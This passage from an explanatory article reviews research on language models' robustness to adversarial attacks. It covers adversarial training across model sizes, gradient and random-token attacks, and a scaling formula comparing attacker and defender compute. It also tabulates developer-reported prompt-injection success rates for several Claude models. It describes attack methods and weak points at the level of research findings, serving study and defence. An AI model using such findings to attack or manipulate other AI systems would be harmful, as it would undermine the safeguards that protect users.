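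Adversarial training made the benefit of size much more consistent. In one of its first experiments, FAR.AI tested adversarially trained models on film reviews, using a gradient search three times as long as the one in training. After ten rounds of training, the attack still fooled the smaller models about half the time but the larger ones less than 20% of the time.

In another early experiment, the researchers trained models on the random-token attack and tested them with the gradient attack. The larger models gained some protection and the smaller ones hardly any. This is some evidence that training on random text can help against an attacker, but the training wasn't pure noise, because the attack kept drawing random tokens until some fooled the model. Both attacks also put their ten tokens in the same place, and the researchers suggest that the larger models may have learned to ignore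 the last ten tokens when they look suspicious. The model that Jia and Liang trained in 2017 had apparently learned a similar shortcut, and it failed when they moved the misleading sentence.

In the harder tests by Chen and colleagues, training on random injections protected a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model no better than it protected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two models differ in more than size, but the comparison offers no evidence that random training protects against a determined attacker when the model is larger.

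### Which side gains from more computing power

Larger models learned from fewer attacked examples in the experiments by Howe and colleagues, but each example took more computation, so reaching a given level of robustness cost more overall. The team also compared the computing power spent on attack and defence. For spam, they estimated how much an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results follow roughly straight lines, which correspond to this formula:

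> attack computation needed = c × (computation spent on adversarial training)ᵇ

The constant c sets the starting level. The exponent b was below 1 for every model size, so attackers have the advantage. If b were 0.5, for example, a developer who doubled the training would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much compute. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of very large models might eventually gain the advantage. They are extrapolating from fairly small models and simple classification tasks.

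### What developers report

Developers' own tests cover much stronger models and more realistic tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including tests in which the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning on.

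| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |

The same model's attack success rate varied enormously with the setting, so a single rate is a poor measure of its security. Repeated attempts also revealed many more weaknesses, though the success rate against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts was 63%, well below the 99% expected if the attempts were independent.

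Greater capability didn't consistently improve security. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on a difficult coding benchmark, more than twice the 13.4% of Opus 4.8. An adaptive attack in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. If these are rates per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would still succeed against Fable 5 about 56% of the time. Anthropic said the underlying model was broadly as vulnerable overall to attacks on agents as Opus 4.8 and another earlier model, although it had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark.

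These reports can't isolate the effect of size, because successive models also differ in their training and attackers keep improving. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in its coding test, while the automated attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report broke through in most coding scenarios against the newer Opus 5. The tests were different, so these results don't show that Opus 5 is less secure. The rates also can't be applied to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.
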